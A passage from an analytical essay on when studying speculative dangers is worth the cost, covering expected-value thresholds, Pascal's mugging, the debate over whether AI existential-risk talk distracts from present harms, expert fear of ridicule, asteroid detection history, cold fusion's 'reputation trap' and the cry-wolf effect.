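A critic who accepts the figures for r and L but says this study would waste money therefore has to argue that p is below 1 in 10,000. Calling the danger speculative or probably not real isn't enough, because someone who is 99.9% sure it isn't real still puts p at 1 in 1,000, and by this test should support the study.

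The critic could dispute r instead. If governments were likely to ignore the findings, or if little could be done about the danger, r might be only 1/1,000, and p would have to exceed 1% before a $10 million study paid for itself. A study that could not change anyone's decision has an r of zero and is worth nothing by this test, however terrible the danger. But r can be high when research reveals a danger long before it arrives, as a telescope survey can with an asteroid. Because r tends to fall as the obvious questions get answered, the case for spending a first $10 million does not automatically justify spending a tenth $10 million.

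The test compares funding the study with leaving the money unspent. Nordmann and Rip would object that the money could do good elsewhere, and the test can allow for this. Suppose the same $10 million would prevent $50 million of harm from hospital infections. The study then has to be worth more than $50 million, which requires p to be above 1 in 2,000.

The formula also leaves out the money a study can save by showing that a feared danger does not exist. Suppose a frightened government is about to spend $500 million on precautions against such a danger. A study with a 1 in 10 chance of correctly persuading it to stop would be worth $50 million in expected savings alone. Even a sceptic, such as a chemist who is sure that nanobots are impossible, could therefore want an academy to investigate them, because he expects its report to agree with him.

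### Invented probabilities and endless candidates

For a speculative risk, p may be little more than a guess. Suppose informed people's estimates of p range from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. With r at 1/10 and L at $1 trillion, the most we should spend on a study ranges from $100,000 to $100 million. A $50,000 review of the existing literature passes the test anywhere in that range. A $10 million study passes only if p is at least 1 in 10,000, and the estimates fall on both sides of that figure.

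Critics of research on existential risk complain that its supporters often assign a modest-sounding probability to a strange claim without new evidence, then rely on the enormous stakes to make their case. The complaint is fair, because "one in a thousand" sounds more careful than "I can't rule it out" but may rest on no more evidence. However, a critic who puts the probability at practically zero has also chosen a number, perhaps because the idea sounds like science fiction. Both estimates need reasons, such as a mechanism by which the harm would occur or an experiment that rules one out. The biologists who warned about mirror life could explain how a mirror bacterium might evade an immune system, and their colleagues could check that explanation.

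Another difficulty is that anyone can think up new dangers. A thousand studies that each passed the test on their own would together cost $10 billion at $10 million each. A funder with a limited budget has to rank them, and can save a great deal by starting with brief checks. An afternoon with a chemist may be enough to rule out a danger that depends on an impossible reaction.

Long lists also help check invented probabilities. If someone lists 10,000 dangers and gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, she is predicting that about ten are real. If hundreds have been well tested and none turned out to be real, she should start to wonder whether 1 in 1,000 is too high for the rest.

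### Pascal's mugging

The test gives its strangest results when p is tiny and L is vast. Suppose a stranger asks a foundation for $10 million to study his theory that a certain musical chord will destroy civilisation. The foundation puts p at one in a trillion. With r at 1/10 and L at $1 trillion, the study is worth ten cents. The stranger then says he forgot to count the generations who would never be born, which makes the loss a hundred million times larger. The study now breaks even, although he has given no evidence about the chord. He can also offset any cut the foundation makes to p by claiming a still larger L.

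This is a version of Pascal's mugging, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising him a fantastic reward. Pascal had argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to bet on God. If L were infinite, the study would pass the test at any p above zero. The loss of civilisation would be enormous but finite, so a low enough p can still make a study a bad use of money.

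One proposed solution is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 because it was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such a man does not fear. Some modern defenders of the idea prefer far smaller cut-offs. Buffon's cut-off happens to equal the probability at which the $10 million study breaks even.

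The main objection is that small risks add up. Suppose a danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, well above Buffon's cut-off, but could arise in any of 20 equally likely ways. Each way has a chance of 1 in 20,000, which is below the cut-off. Someone who considered them separately would ignore them all, and so miss a danger she should have counted. Whether she counts the danger therefore depends on how finely she divides it.

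A more careful proposal avoids this by ranking a choice's possible outcomes from best to worst, then ignoring the extremes at each end until their combined probability reaches the cut-off. This way, the 20 routes to the same disaster count together. But risks can also add up over many choices. An airline that ignored a 1 in 20,000 chance of a crash on each flight would have about a 63% chance of at least one crash in 20,000 flights.

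Some philosophers would limit L instead, so that beyond some point a larger disaster hardly counts as worse. But it is hard to explain why the last billion deaths should matter less than the first. Others would lower p as the claimed stakes rise, arguing that someone who says he can affect a trillion lives needs more evidence than someone who says he can affect one. This answers the stranger, who had no evidence to begin with, but works less well against a scientist with good evidence of a very large danger.

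All of these proposals have problems, but the musical chord example has a simpler defect. The foundation cannot tell whether the probability is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, so multiplying it by an immense loss gives an answer that means very little. Other tiny probabilities can be calculated. We can work out the chance of winning a lottery twice in a row, for example, because we know how lotteries work.

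A 1 in 1,000 chance that a danger is real is much higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. People insure their houses against fire without expecting them to burn down. A critic may have good reasons to think that the 1 in 1,000 estimate is invented, but comparing the person who made it to a mugger doesn't strengthen that objection.

### Whether attention is a fixed stock

Nordmann and Rip assumed that thinking more about remote possibilities would mean thinking less about present ones. This must be true for one person with limited time, but it need not hold for a whole society, because a new concern can attract people and money that would never have gone to the old one.

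The same assumption appears in the argument that attention to remote dangers from artificial intelligence distracts from its present harms. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises the editorial and asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues for one such connection, that the harm AI already does to societies and their politics could make other existential risks worse. If so, some work on present harms would also reduce remote risks.

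*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people, that tested whether frightening people about the distant future makes them less concerned about the present. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

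Participants then rated various harms. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance of the harm within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about existential risk. The adjusted P values account for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

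| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
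| Likelihood, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harms. Ratings for six of the seven immediate harms also rose, though only one increase was significant after adjustment. If the distraction argument were right about public concern, these ratings should have fallen. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

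The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 suggests that the third result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distracting effect therefore remains possible, but a fall as large as the second experiment's looks unlikely, at least among Americans.

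These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because someone rating harms on separate scales can rate them all highly. Asking participants to divide $100 between causes would have forced them to choose. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than the years of news coverage that critics complain about.

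Many critics are in any case more concerned about companies and governments than about the public. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct their argument roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they make laws.
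- Premise 2: If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
- Conclusion: Talk of existential risk from AI distracts from the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect in Premise 1 has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed other people at about the same time. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down.

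Their legislative example is California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. They also cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding and that public interest in the subject held steady or grew. They reject Premise 2 as well, because attention is not always zero-sum, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about discrimination might prioritise cleaning biased material out of training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider it useless.

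Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so a reader might want to check which examples they chose. The examples show that present harms still get attention, but not how much they would have received otherwise. Funding for AI ethics could have grown, for example, but by less than it would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. The Californian veto has the same limitation, because legislators had already spent time on the bill when Newsom rejected it.

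The survey experiments don't settle this either. Hoes and Gilardi questioned members of the public, so their results don't show whether talk of existential risk affects funding, regulators' attention or which issues reach the political agenda. These are more likely to be zero-sum than worry is, because parliamentary committees have limited sitting days and foundations have limited grant money.

A cause can lose funding even when concern for it has not changed. The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, describes in *Of Course Prioritizing Climate Change Means Deprioritizing Other Things* how it lost support for its work on farming when Breakthrough Energy, a separate organisation founded by Bill Gates, shut down much of its giving. The institute believed Gates wanted the money partly to replace foreign aid the US government had cancelled. It found this hard to resent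 because it thought poverty and public health mattered more in poor countries. A survey of everyone involved might have found them as concerned about farming as before.

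## How fear of embarrassment changes what experts say

An expert who fears embarrassment can keep quiet about a danger, or dismiss it, without thinking it any less likely. Outsiders cannot see what she privately believes, so they usually assume she means what she says.

Imagine a virologist who thinks there is a 10% chance that a new laboratory technique could start a pandemic. Because she expects her colleagues to laugh if she says so, she tells a journalist that the idea is science fiction. The journalist reports that experts dismiss it. A second virologist, who had the same worry, reads the article and decides that he must have overlooked something. When another journalist calls, he sincerely dismisses the danger too. Newspapers have now quoted two experts dismissing the risk, though neither has found any evidence that the technique is safe.

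Embarrassment is a sign that a claim is wrong only if scientists mostly ridicule claims that deserve it. That is less likely if they join in the ridicule partly to protect themselves.

### What a dismissal is worth

Suppose a newspaper reader thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, then hears an expert dismiss it. How far the reader should lower that estimate depends on how often the expert dismisses real dangers and how often the expert dismisses unreal ones.

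An expert who says what she thinks might dismiss 20% of real dangers and 95% of unreal ones. If a danger has a 10% chance of being real, then out of 1,000 like it, 100 would be real and 900 would not. She would dismiss 20 of the real ones and 855 of the others. Only 20 of those 875 would be real, so her dismissal should lower the reader's probability from 10% to about 2%.

If fear of ridicule led her to dismiss 80% of the real dangers, she would dismiss 80 real ones and the same 855 unreal ones, so about 9% of the dangers she dismissed (80 of 935) would be real. She would know as much as before, but a reader could learn almost nothing from her dismissal, because its likelihood ratio would have risen from about 0.21 to 0.84, close to 1. If a precaution were worth taking whenever the chance of a real danger exceeded 5%, a reader who trusted her dismissal would wrongly reject it.

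Fear of embarrassment makes an expert's dismissal of a danger weaker evidence against the danger, but not evidence for it. Scorn would support a claim only if experts were more likely to scorn true claims than false ones, yet people with unpopular theories sometimes take it as a sign that they are right.

Pressure also reduces what we learn when several experts agree. If three candid experts each looked into the danger separately and dismissed it, the probability would fall from 10% to about 0.1%. If only one of them looked into it and the others repeated what she said, the probability should fall only to about 2%, however many more experts repeated it.

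### Why it can pay to agree

Economists have modelled why people with good information might ignore it to protect their reputations. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein imagine managers who choose investments one after another and want to appear able. Able managers tend to pick up the same information about an investment, while poor ones pick up only noise, so observers judge a manager partly by whether she chose what the others chose. A manager may therefore make an investment she has reason to think is bad because the manager before her made it. If it fails, observers will suspect that able managers were unlucky, whereas if she refuses and it succeeds, she will be the only one who was wrong.

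An expert on a speculative danger is in a similar position. If she wrongly dismissed the danger, her whole field would share the blame with her, but if she raised a false alarm, she might be blamed alone.

In *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen consider a single expert who reports what she has learned to an audience. The audience later finds out what happened and uses this to judge how well informed she was. Even if she has no other stake in the matter, she has a reason to shift her report towards what the audience already expects. The audience learns at most a rough version of what she knows.

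Suppose everyone puts the chance of D at 10%, and a biologist then gets a laboratory result that is four times as probable if D is real. Her odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, so she now puts D at about 31%. A reporter asks her whether D is real. If she wants events to prove her right, she should say no, because there is still a 69% chance that it isn't. But she would have said no without the result too, so the reporter learns nothing about it from her answer. The rise from 10% to 31% could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to take a precaution.

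Jeffrey's advice that scientists report probabilities would help here, because no single event can prove "31%" wrong. But it would not solve the problem entirely, since colleagues who think D is absurd may laugh at "31%" as readily as at "yes."

In both models, the truth comes out. With a speculative danger, this may take decades or never happen, and until then an expert's colleagues can judge her only by whether her views sound sensible to them. That probably makes the common view even more attractive.

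### When a warning costs something

People often find a warning more convincing if the person giving it has something to lose. Several of the biologists who warned about mirror life, for example, had once hoped to make it. But the potential loss makes a warning stronger evidence only if it deters mistaken warnings more than correct ones.

The candid expert in the example above warns about 80% of real dangers and 5% of unreal ones. The table shows three ways ridicule might change these rates. In each row, the reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real.

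| Effect of ridicule | Warns if real | Warns if not real | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Probability after a warning | Probability after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ridicule | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% | 2% |
| Deters only correct warnings | 20% | 5% | 4 | 31% | 9% |
| Deters both equally | 20% | 1.25% | 16 | 64% | 8% |
| Deters mistaken warnings more | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 82% | 8% |

If careful scientists dread ridicule while cranks enjoy it or have no reputation left to lose, ridicule might deter only correct warnings. A warning would then be weaker evidence of danger than it would be without the ridicule. But if the prospect of ridicule makes people check their work, and those with poor evidence stay silent, it might deter mistaken warnings more than correct ones. The remaining warnings would then deserve more attention.

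It helps to ask what a particular person stands to lose or gain by speaking out. A toxicologist who warns about her own employer's product risks her job, while a commentator who sells books about the end of the world may lose more by keeping quiet. Even a heavy sacrifice mainly shows that people believe what they say, and sincere people can be wrong. Finding out whether insiders' warnings have come true more often than other people's would require checking the historical record.

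Speaking up can have severe consequences for experts. Carl Cranor writes in *Protecting Early Warners and Late Victims* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, that many scientists who gave early warnings of harm were harassed for it. The harassment alone is little evidence of whether they were right, since a company may resent a false warning about its product as much as a true one.

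### The smoke-filled room

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how other people's calm affects someone who sees a sign of danger. For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

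The researchers also tested groups of three real participants. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each participant had acted independently, with a 75% chance of reporting it, someone would have done so in about 98% of groups.

Grace (2021), a researcher who studies the future of AI, quotes the silent students' later explanations. They said they had decided it was not a fire, and didn't mention being afraid of looking silly. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the others. Some may have been hiding their embarrassment, but others may really have changed their minds, like the second virologist.

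In 2017 Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, tried to explain why people were not acting on the danger from artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He used an experiment in which people often stayed in a room filling with smoke when others there ignored it. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but gets people out of a building because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that there would never be such an alarm for artificial general intelligence, and concluded that people should not wait for one.

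Grace agrees that embarrassment slows people's response to risks, but she doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a participant sitting with actors stayed in the room even after a smoke alarm rang. She thinks real alarms help mostly by waking people up, or because a school or university orders everyone out. She points out that societies have acted on uncertain evidence without an equivalent of an alarm. Concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA began with a few people and spread through argument. Similarly, when there may be a fire, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, someone else gets up to look, and the group gradually becomes more or less worried.

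Grace also questions whether fear of looking afraid explains the original results. In an earlier experiment, Darley and Latané had participants overhear someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Participants were less likely to help if they thought other people could hear it too. Nobody could see what they did, so it is hard to attribute this to embarrassment. Grace also expects that she would find it just as awkward to leave a room full of people because $100 bills were falling outside the window, though this would not make her look frightened. People may instead dislike standing out, or feel that leaving first amounts to telling everyone else to follow.

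If she is right, the pressure can also work in the opposite direction. In a group where everyone is alarmed, the person who doubts the danger stands out. Members would then risk little embarrassment by giving a warning, and a dismissal from one of them would be more informative than usual. Anyone correcting for social pressure has to find out which way it pushes the experts in question.

Grace adds that the groups may not have been mistaken. Two calm companions are some evidence that nothing is wrong, and nothing was wrong in the experiment. The students also had only a few minutes to decide, whereas experts have years to examine a danger and can write to a trusted colleague before saying anything in public.

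### Understatement in climate science

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues concluded in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013) that major climate assessments had tended to understate several important changes, although critics have often accused climate scientists of exaggerating. Between 1993 and 2006, for example, sea level rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate had been less than 2. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists value restraint and fear losing credibility if they sound dramatic, so they demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a reassuring one.

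This fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, in which experts shade their reports without abandoning them. But a low forecast can have other causes. Scientists could not model ice-sheet flow well, and a panel that leaves out what it cannot calculate may produce a low figure even if no member fears embarrassment. Climate scientists also agreed that the danger existed, so they were choosing between a high figure and a low one. Someone who thinks her whole field will laugh at her has more reason to keep quiet than they did.

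### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

Astronomers had unusually good evidence for the danger from asteroids. They could work out how often large objects hit the Earth and the Moon by counting craters on the Moon and dating the rocks that the Apollo astronauts brought back. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, Chapman (1998) gives the rate for objects wider than 1 kilometre as about one every 100,000 years, or a 1 in 1,000 chance each century. Slightly larger ones could threaten civilisation. Averaged over time, he says, large impacts would kill hundreds of people a year, a toll similar to that of some familiar natural hazards. But no such impact has happened in recorded history, and people found the idea funny, a reaction Chapman calls the "giggle factor".

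In 1981 he took part in a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, where scientists estimated the danger and discussed how to find and deflect an asteroid. Their report never appeared. Some people suspected that NASA had found it too controversial, but Chapman later interviewed several of those involved and concluded that the chairman, Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

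Other obstacles look more like those the economists describe. In 1988 Chapman and his colleague David Morrison submitted a short paper on the present danger to a conference about mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort rational discussion of what killed the dinosaurs. After an appeal, they allowed a poster but not a talk.

In 1990 a congressional committee directed NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to stop them. Morrison chaired the study of how to find them, known as the Spaceguard Survey. Its 1992 report proposed six telescopes that would find about three-quarters of all dangerous objects over 25 years. Most of the others were comets, which are harder to spot in time.

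A workshop on deflecting asteroids, held the same year at Los Alamos National Laboratory, made the subject look ridiculous. The nuclear physicist Edward Teller and other supporters of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme took part. Some speakers proposed weapons against small objects that would have burned up harmlessly in the atmosphere, and Teller wanted to deflect an asteroid with a bomb as practice. Journalists became suspicious because the organisers kept them out, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about asteroids in a speech, columnists made fun of him.

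NASA printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press releases. The table compares the main proposals with what NASA spent.

| Year | Plan or budget | Cost | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Spaceguard Survey's proposal | $50 million to build, about $10 million a year to run | 90% of Earth-crossing asteroids over 1 km, in 25 years |
| 1993 | NASA's extra money for searches | Less than $500,000 | Improve existing searches |
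| 1995 | Proposal from a committee under Shoemaker | About $60 million | Two-thirds of threatening objects, in 10 years |
| 1998 | NASA's spending on searches | $1.4–1.8 million a year | 90% of hazardous asteroids over 1 km, in 10 years |
| 1998 | Estimate of the running costs that NASA's aim required | About $4 million a year | The same 90%, in 20 years |

Chapman partly blames the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller for NASA's reluctance. But Wesley Huntress, the senior NASA official responsible, also thought that asteroid searches competed with the basic research he favoured. That is the argument from wasted resources, and he could have made it even if he had no fear of ridicule.

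In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. Before the last fragment hit, Congress asked NASA for a new plan. Shoemaker's committee produced one the following year, but NASA advised against it because of budget pressures. Interest faded until March 1998, when astronomers announced a small chance that a mile-wide asteroid would hit the Earth in 2028, then withdrew the claim a day later. At a hearing that May, members of Congress from both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the danger, and NASA announced that it would roughly double its spending on searches. In 2011, NASA reported that astronomers had found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre.

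Astronomers learned little about the danger to the Earth from the collision with Jupiter. According to Chapman, their estimates were already robust by 1990 and had not changed much in decades. But other people began to react differently to the subject. This is good evidence that people can go on laughing at a danger for years after scientists have worked out how likely it is. However, it comes from a participant who wanted the searches to expand, and it does not prove the low budgets were a mistake. Chapman also opposed building defences in advance and thought many other hazards deserved more urgent attention.

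### The reputation trap

Asteroid searches became respectable after people had watched a comet hit a planet, but Price thinks that some subjects stay disreputable. He calls them reputation traps, because anyone who examines them seriously loses standing. Other scientists avoid these subjects for fear of losing their own standing, and nobody listens to the scientists who do study them.

Price's main example is cold fusion, which is a hoped-for source of energy rather than a danger. He thinks the same reasoning applies because wrongly dismissing a clean and abundant energy source could also do enormous harm.

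In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, in a tabletop experiment at room temperature. Many laboratories tried to reproduce it and most failed. By 1994 the physicist David Goodstein was calling cold fusion "a pariah field".

In *Gatekeeping*, Price and two physicists who work on cold fusion argue that scientists made up their minds about it too quickly (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026). They point out that Fleischmann and Pons had published too few details for anyone to repeat their experiment exactly. They also cite a report that the two chemists had found excess heat in only 10–20% of their electrodes, while a well-known failed attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested just one. If those figures are right, a single test would have failed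 80–90% of the time even if the effect was real. The likelihood ratio for one failure would therefore be at least 0.8, which is very weak evidence against cold fusion, although many such failures together would count for more.

Some writers think fear of an embarrassing false positive may have hurried the verdict on cold fusion. The journal *Nature* had been heavily criticized for a 1988 paper that seemed to support homeopathy, published nine months before the cold fusion press conference. In 1990 one of its editors, David Lindley, wondered whether "unrestrained mockery" would have finished off cold fusion sooner. His models of scientific confidence were Lord Kelvin, who was wrong about the age of the Sun, and Ernest Rutherford, who was wrong about atomic power.

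Scientists with great prestige had more freedom to be open-minded. When a panel for the US Department of Energy was finishing its largely negative report on cold fusion in 1989, its co-chairman Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize, threatened to resign unless the report included a preamble saying that nobody had convincingly proved or disproved all the claims. The panel agreed, and the other co-chairman later wrote that losing Ramsey would have damaged the report's impact. Another Nobel laureate, Julian Schwinger, treated cold fusion as a working hypothesis and looked for a mechanism that might explain it. Even he met what he called "contempt" from a journal's reviewers, and he resigned from the American Physical Society.

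Price says the reasoning inside a reputation trap is circular. Scientists ignore new positive results because they consider cold fusion pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because the early attempts to reproduce it failed. In 1993 Goodstein watched an Italian friend, Francesco Scaramuzzi, tell physicists in Rome that new experiments had answered the main criticisms. The audience listened politely, but Goodstein thought they left feeling only sad that such a fine scientist was still obsessed with cold fusion.

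A bad reputation can also make a field worse. Goodstein observed that cold-fusion researchers rarely criticised one another because they did not want to help their opponents, so that "crackpots flourish". An outsider would have been right to see a lot of poor work in the field, but some of it resulted from the field's isolation and would have appeared whether or not cold fusion was real.

Google's involvement gave cold fusion research some respectability. The company funded about 12 projects involving some 30 researchers, who reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of cold fusion but could not rule it out. The European Union then awarded two grants totalling about €9.7 million, and the public description of one cited Google's work. In 2022 ARPA-E, a US government agency that supports early-stage energy research, launched a programme of about $10 million for eight projects.

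Oddly, the Google experiments greatly improved the reputation of cold fusion research even though their result was negative. If anything, they should have made people think cold fusion was less likely to be real. Messinger and colleagues reply that Google's researchers, like the laboratories in 1989, lacked the detail needed to reproduce the earlier experiments. They think scientists very probably dismissed some interesting new physics. They say they are not detached observers, and two of them belong to a team in the ARPA-E programme.

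### Price's forecasts and Rossi's device

In 2011 Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer, claimed to have a cold-fusion reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. That same year, a team of well-regarded physicists reported that particles called neutrinos had travelled faster than light. A physicist friend of Price found the neutrino result more believable, because respectable scientists had measured it and Rossi had a "somewhat chequered past". Price disagreed, because Rossi's claim, unlike the neutrino result, did not contradict a basic principle of physics. They bet a dinner on it. The neutrino result turned out to be caused by a badly connected optical cable.

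By 2015 Price was optimistic about Rossi. Swedish and Italian physicists had tested Rossi's device twice and reported far more heat than chemistry could explain, and a larger version was being tested in Florida. Price wrote that it was probably too late to dismantle the reputation trap around cold fusion, because the field was "going to be mainstream soon, in any case".

The Florida trial ended in 2016, and the appointed inspector reported that the machine had produced many times more energy than it used. Rossi's financial backer, Industrial Heat, did not believe the report and refused to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, then settled out of court in 2017. Price went to a demonstration of a newer version in Stockholm that year and found it unconvincing. In 2019 he conceded that Rossi had failed to provide even fairly convincing evidence and acknowledged signs of dishonesty in Rossi's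 dealings with Industrial Heat, but he still thought Rossi might have "something".

In 2022 Price gave at least an 80% probability to the claims of another company, Clean Planet of Japan, which says its devices produce heat that chemistry cannot explain. A Japanese business website had reported that the technology would be on the market in 2023. But Messinger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that neither Clean Planet nor anyone else had yet released a working prototype reactor. They describe a field that has public funding again but still lacks an experiment that other laboratories can reliably repeat. More than ten years after Price's forecast, the field is still some way from the mainstream.

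Price may still be right that the field deserved attention. He suggests that a 5% chance of new physics or clean energy would be enough, and a mistaken estimate of 80% doesn't show that 5% was too high. But his forecasts show how easy it is to overcorrect for ridicule. For example, he attributed the lack of Western news coverage of Clean Planet to the reputation trap. If he was right, the lack of coverage should have counted little against the company, but it still gave no support to the company's claims.

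### Reputation as a filter

Scientists cannot examine every strange claim, so they use reputation to judge where other people have already looked. Price calls reputation indispensable for quality control and accepts that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. The physicist who distrusted Rossi because of his past was using reputation this way, and it worked better than Price's reasoning about physics. But relying on reputation would have misled the physicist about the neutrinos if he had bet on them at even odds.

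Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 unconventional claims, of which ten are correct, and needs a day to check each. If she checks only those from people with good reputations, she might check eight of the correct claims and 100 of the mistaken ones. That saves her 892 days but misses two correct claims, so the filter is worthwhile if each missed claim matters less than 446 days of her work. Most claims would matter less than that, but a warning about a pandemic might matter more.

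Fear of embarrassment has benefits too. A scientist who expects colleagues to mock a mistake has a reason to check her calculations before calling a journalist. The astronomers who announced that an asteroid might hit Earth in 2028 should have done this. Grace suggests that embarrassment might also restrain people who would otherwise take expensive precautions against everything.

The filter works best when the people who dismiss a claim have examined it or learned from someone who did. In 2009 the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked the physicist Rob Duncan to inspect a cold-fusion laboratory in Israel. He had assumed others had debunked cold fusion long ago, but came away thinking the excess heat was real. A prominent professor then telephoned to rebuke him and, according to Duncan, refused to go through the data. Duncan may have been wrong about the heat, but evidence of that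 would have been a specific error in the measurements rather than the professor's anger.

Asking experts separately can also help. When the Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again in 2004, a third of its 18 reviewers were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions at low energies, which few people would have guessed from the field's reputation. Asking the reviewers individually revealed this disagreement but didn't show who was right. Grace recommends letting people discuss a worry with one other person before they face a large group. An anonymous survey would go further, but it would also remove one reason experts have to be careful.

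## Whether false alarms make later warnings less effective

An expert who raises a false alarm may feel foolish, but other people could suffer more than she does if they stop listening to her and ignore a later warning that is correct. The most practical version of the argument from embarrassment is that experts should save their warnings for dangers they are fairly sure about, because each false alarm uses up some of their limited credibility.

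Lost credibility is one harm of a false alarm, so it belongs in C when we calculate the action threshold. In the earlier example, C was 1 and L was 99, which gave a threshold of 1%. Suppose a false alarm would also make 5% of people ignore the next warning, which has a 20% chance of being correct and concerns an equally harmful danger. That adds 5% × 20% × 99, or about 1 unit, to C, and raises the threshold to almost 2%. For the threshold to reach 10%, a single false alarm would have to make about half of people ignore the next warning. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much false alarms reduce people's response to later warnings.

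### Measuring the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency of people to respond less to warnings after false alarms. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it by telling people to expect painful shocks and then cancelling the shocks. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he found that every false alarm made the warnings less believable.

Nautilus also describes Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a large dam in Washington State. In July 2020 a crew accidentally set off the town's siren, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Residents jammed the roads trying to escape. It was the first of eight false alarms in four years. The mayor says he drove to the evacuation site in the hills when the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming. The director of the local senior centre, however, thinks the experience left her organisation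 better prepared.

People can also tire of warnings about real dangers. University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) reports that public responses to alerts prevented up to 45% of casualties in the first months of the war, but the alerts became less effective over time. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues used data from 580,000 phones to track people's movements during Chilean wildfires in 2024 (*Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts*, 2025). Connectivity fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first alerts, as people fled, but later messages had less effect. The fire was real, and many people may already have left. To isolate the effect of false alarms, researchers need to compare people who have had many with similar people who have had few.

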